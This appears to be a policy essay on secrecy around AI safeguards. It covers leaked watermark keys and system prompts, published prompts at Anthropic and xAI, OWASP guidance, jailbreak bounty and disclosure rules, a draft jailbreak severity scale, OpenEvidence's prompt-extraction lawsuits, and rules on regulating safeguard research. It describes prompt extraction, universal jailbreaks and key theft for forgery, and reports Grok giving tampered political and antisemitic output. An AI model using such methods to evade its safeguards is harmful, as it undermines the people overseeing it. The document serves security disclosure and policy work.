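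Being easy to replace does not seem to make a secret last longer. PhotoDNA lasted longest and is very hard to replace, because services store the numbers it computes instead of the illegal pictures, and a new formula would require someone to recompute those numbers from the originals. Replacing a secret mainly limits the damage after a leak, and even a replaced watermark key has to stay in use for a while. Text that Claude wrote last month still carries last month's key, so the detector has to try the old keys as well as the new one. If each key wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, a company that changes keys monthly and checks a year's worth will wrongly flag about 12 in 1,000. Anyone who has stolen an old key can also keep forging text with it until the company stops accepting that key.

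A secret with no known leak may also have leaked privately. Krawetz had worked out PhotoDNA before he published his description, and he might never have published it if Apple's plans had not made the subject topical. People who extract system prompts usually want an audience, but someone who stole a watermark key to forge texts would want to keep the theft quiet, because publicity would prompt the company to change the key.

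Silence is therefore weaker evidence that a key hasn't leaked than that a prompt hasn't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a secret has leaked. Hearing nothing lowers that chance to about 1% if 95% of people who obtain a prompt post it, but only to about 18% if 10% of people who obtain a key would reveal it.

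## What developers and lawmakers do about exposure

A developer that can't tell whether its secrets have leaked has to plan as if they might have. Some developers now publish their system prompts, some pay people to report jailbreaks, and at least one has sued competitors for extracting its prompt. These choices give some idea of how much each company values secrecy, although companies often have commercial motives too.

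### Publishing the prompt

Anthropic began publishing system prompts in August 2024. The first batch covered three models, and the company promised to add future changes (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). Amanda Askell, a researcher at the company, had already posted and explained a Claude 3 prompt that March.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior* reported that the employee who announced the new policy gave no reason for it. The Decoder's *Anthropic reveals some of Claude's secret sauce* described the aim as transparency and noted that companies usually treated prompts as trade secrets. In 2026 Anthropic said that it doesn't consider getting Claude to reveal its system prompt a cybersecurity risk and doesn't try to prevent it.

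According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which Claude uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions used when web search is on, which helps explain why leaked prompts are so much longer than official ones. If Anthropic sees little danger in people reading the prompt, it probably withholds the rest more for convenience or commercial value than for safety.

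Elon Musk's company xAI started publishing Grok's prompts after an incident in May 2025. In a statement reprinted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company said that on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to put the prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change.

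Published prompts can expose tampering only if they are complete and up to date. Readers who find nothing alarming in an outdated prompt may be more misled than if they had no prompt to check. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison could not find that line in the published prompt history. He recommended that xAI update the published prompts automatically, because its manual process was clearly inadequate. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page still listed the last prompt update as 18 November 2025, although FAR.AI had tested a newer model, Grok 4.5, in July 2026.

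Most large developers do not publish the system prompts for their leading models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies in November 2025 and found no such prompts from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. These companies may want to protect their work from competitors, or may see no benefit in publishing it, so the finding doesn't prove that they rely on secret prompts for safety.

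### Designing for a prompt that leaks

A company can keep its system prompt private and still write it on the assumption that someone will read it. OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance for software developers, recommends this in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords and access keys out of it.

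One of the entry's examples is a bank chatbot whose prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. If the prompt alone enforces the limit, a customer can exceed it by persuading the chatbot to allow more. If the bank's payment system rejects transactions over the limit, a customer can still read the limit and even persuade the chatbot to promise $9,000, but the payment won't go through. The shoe shop with the £40 refund limit could have protected itself the same way.

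OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on 3 August 2026 and renamed the entry "Hidden Context Exposure". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the new name covers everything the model receives that the user doesn't see. That includes tool descriptions and policy documents that the application looks up during a conversation. The wider scope fits the Fable 5.2 leak, which was mostly tool descriptions and task manuals.

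In the new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications, OWASP treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse. For instance, someone who knows which tools a chatbot can use has a better idea of what to trick it into doing. OWASP rates the severity of an exposure from informational to critical, depending on what an attacker can do next. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, hidden context should not be the sole control on what users may do. That wording leaves some room for secrecy as an extra layer.

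OWASP's advice works best when ordinary software can check the rule. A payment system can compare two numbers, but no check that simple can determine whether a question about a virus comes from a student or from someone who wants a weapon. For harmful content, OWASP also recommends a separate system outside the model, which in practice is usually a classifier with private rules. A company that follows the advice may therefore still have secret rules, but users will have to infer them from refusals because the chatbot can't recite them.

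### Rewarding discovery, with conditions

OpenAI and Anthropic invite outsiders to look for jailbreaks but usually require them to keep their findings confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that these were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, so both work with people who would benefit from easier reporting.

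Both companies run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted into the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and let the company grade their findings by criteria they can't see. Under Anthropic's agreement, researchers need the company's consent to publish a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed.

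Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because Anthropic launched the programme after the US government had forced Fable 5 offline. They doubt that it reflects how dangerous the two subjects are.

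Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a researcher who posts a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it gives criminals a chance to use it. After the fix, they argue, continued silence mainly protects the company's reputation. Confidentiality agreements may also stop a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They would also make exceptions for governments and other affected developers.

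Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting other security flaws. Google says it does this because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

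Testers can also get into trouble for testing, because trying to obtain harmful answers breaks most developers' usage rules. Software companies often promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith. This promise, known as a safe harbour, may not protect jailbreakers if the company has excluded jailbreaks from its reporting programme. A safe harbour that explicitly covered them would let testers report findings without risking a ban or a lawsuit. Companies also have a legal reason to leave emailed reports unanswered. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a known risk could help someone sue the developer for negligence.

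### Scoring a jailbreak

People who read a report may disagree about how serious it is. In June 2026, such a disagreement between Anthropic and the US government over the Amazon report led to an export-control order. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls the order unprecedented. When the government lifted it, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws.

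The draft covers only cybersecurity. It has five severity levels for jailbreaks, from informational to critical, each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on the sum of its scores on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Weaker public models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
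| Breadth | How many different targets and kinds of attack it works for | It works for one software flaw | It works for many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public or very easy to find |

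A zero for capability gain puts a jailbreak at the lowest level, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw before any other tool could, it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Anthropic says weaker models could match everything in the Amazon report, so the technique it describes would presumably score at or near zero as well.

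Under the discoverability criterion, a jailbreak's score can rise when someone posts it online, even though the model hasn't changed. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it makes the scale a poor measure of how good a safeguard is, because a developer can keep the score down by getting the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement also doesn't stop anyone else from finding the same technique.

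Anthropic's draft partly protects against understatement. A developer can raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if it has no quick fix, but can't lower it. The developer still chooses the scores that go into the calculation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale, but they would like an independent expert to hear appeals.

### OpenEvidence goes to court

OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for medical professionals, has tried to protect its system prompt as a trade secret. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts, alleging that one of Pathway's founders had repeatedly used the chatbot to try to obtain its full prompt. In June it filed similar suits against two more companies, Doximity and Veracity Health.

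The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether information that a chatbot freely gives out can still be a trade secret. Under US law, the owner of a trade secret must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Pathway (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret, and that the federal law against computer hacking doesn't apply to public websites. A defendant could also cite OWASP's advice as evidence that no careful company expects a prompt to stay private.

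OpenEvidence has a reasonable case too, because the law doesn't require secrets to be perfectly protected. It allows people to take apart a product to see how it works, but not to obtain secrets by misrepresentation. A court might therefore care less about how easy it was to extract the chatbot's prompt than about how the competitor got access. In the Doximity case, OpenEvidence alleges that the competitor posed as a medical professional.

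The courts may not settle this soon. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, a legal guide, describes the Pathway case as perhaps the most closely watched trade-secret suit in Massachusetts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway, and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. OpenEvidence settled with Veracity Health about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). In the remaining case, Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) records Doximity's request in September that the judge dismiss the suit, and a claim by two rivals in November that OpenEvidence was using the courts to harass competitors. Law360 lists no ruling on the prompt.

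Even if a developer won in court, the ruling would protect prompts only from some people. A competitor that can be identified and has assets has good reason to fear a lawsuit, much more than a pseudonymous jailbreaker who posts prompts for an audience. A broad ruling could also deter academics from extracting prompts for research, unless developers gave them a safe harbour.

### What the law lets developers leave out

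Lawmakers in California and the European Union let developers withhold some details from the public but require them to tell officials more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes developers of the most advanced models publish safety documents. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Pandectes, which sells compliance software, says they must publicly describe and justify what they removed, and keep the original text.

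A reader can therefore see that something is missing and learn roughly why. But the permitted reasons are broad. Almost any detail of a filter might help an attacker, so a developer could defend many redactions on cybersecurity grounds. Under the bill text from the California Legislature, large developers also use a confidential channel to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models.

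The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it calls for more detail about safeguards. The Future of Life Institute quotes a measure requiring signatories to write a report on each of their most advanced models, including the model's system prompt and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. Companies send the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code also requires separate technical documentation. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies must give this documentation to the AI Office on request, but the code only recommends that they publish it.

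A company that signs the code may therefore show regulators a prompt that it hides from users. The regulators can then check whether a safeguard exists and what it covers. Outsiders could not do this with the Stable Diffusion filter until researchers decoded its list.

### Classifying research on safeguards

A government could go further and classify research on safeguards, so that only people with security clearance could read it and anyone who leaked it would risk prosecution. This could protect work that outsiders cannot test, such as a method that no product uses yet, and the results of tests run before a model's release. Anthropic has promised US officials early access to some new models and their safeguards, so they may learn which attacks work before the public can try any. A list of unfixed jailbreaks would be especially useful to an attacker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who generally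 favour openness, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

Anthropic quotes the US government's view that in most cases "responsibly disclosing a newly discovered vulnerability is clearly in the national interest". That view concerns software flaws and applies imperfectly to AI safeguards. Software owners need a warning so that they can install a patch. A chatbot's users have nothing to install, so telling the developer may be enough, unless the jailbreak also works on other companies' models, as some do.

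Classification can't hide what anyone with an account can discover by querying a model, such as a jailbreak. Gleave and colleagues combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Classifying those results would have hidden them from people who might demand a fix and done little to stop an attacker from repeating the work.

Civilian defenders would lose a lot if research on AI safeguards were classified. If earlier research had been secret, the developers of the weaker models in FAR.AI's July test might have had no published defences to look up. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would not learn that one was much easier to jailbreak. Researchers without clearance, including many foreign nationals, could not check the government's conclusions or build on them.

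Secrecy could also delay repairs. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that an attacker independently finds a weakness the government has classified. If the developer's whole team can work on the problem and fixes it in one month, the chance that an attacker finds it first is 10%. If only a few engineers have clearance and the repair takes six months, the chance is 47%.

Software security has long used temporary secrecy instead. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of flaws, helped the affected companies fix them, and then published advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, give the developers limited time to fix the problem, and then let the finder publish. It would also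 publish how long each developer took.

In July 2026 researchers from six American universities released a small version of such a clearinghouse, called FLARE-AI. It sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, though developers can choose whether to respond. A full clearinghouse would hold unfixed jailbreaks for many companies' models in one place, which would attract thieves. Short repair deadlines would at least limit how many stolen jailbreaks still worked.
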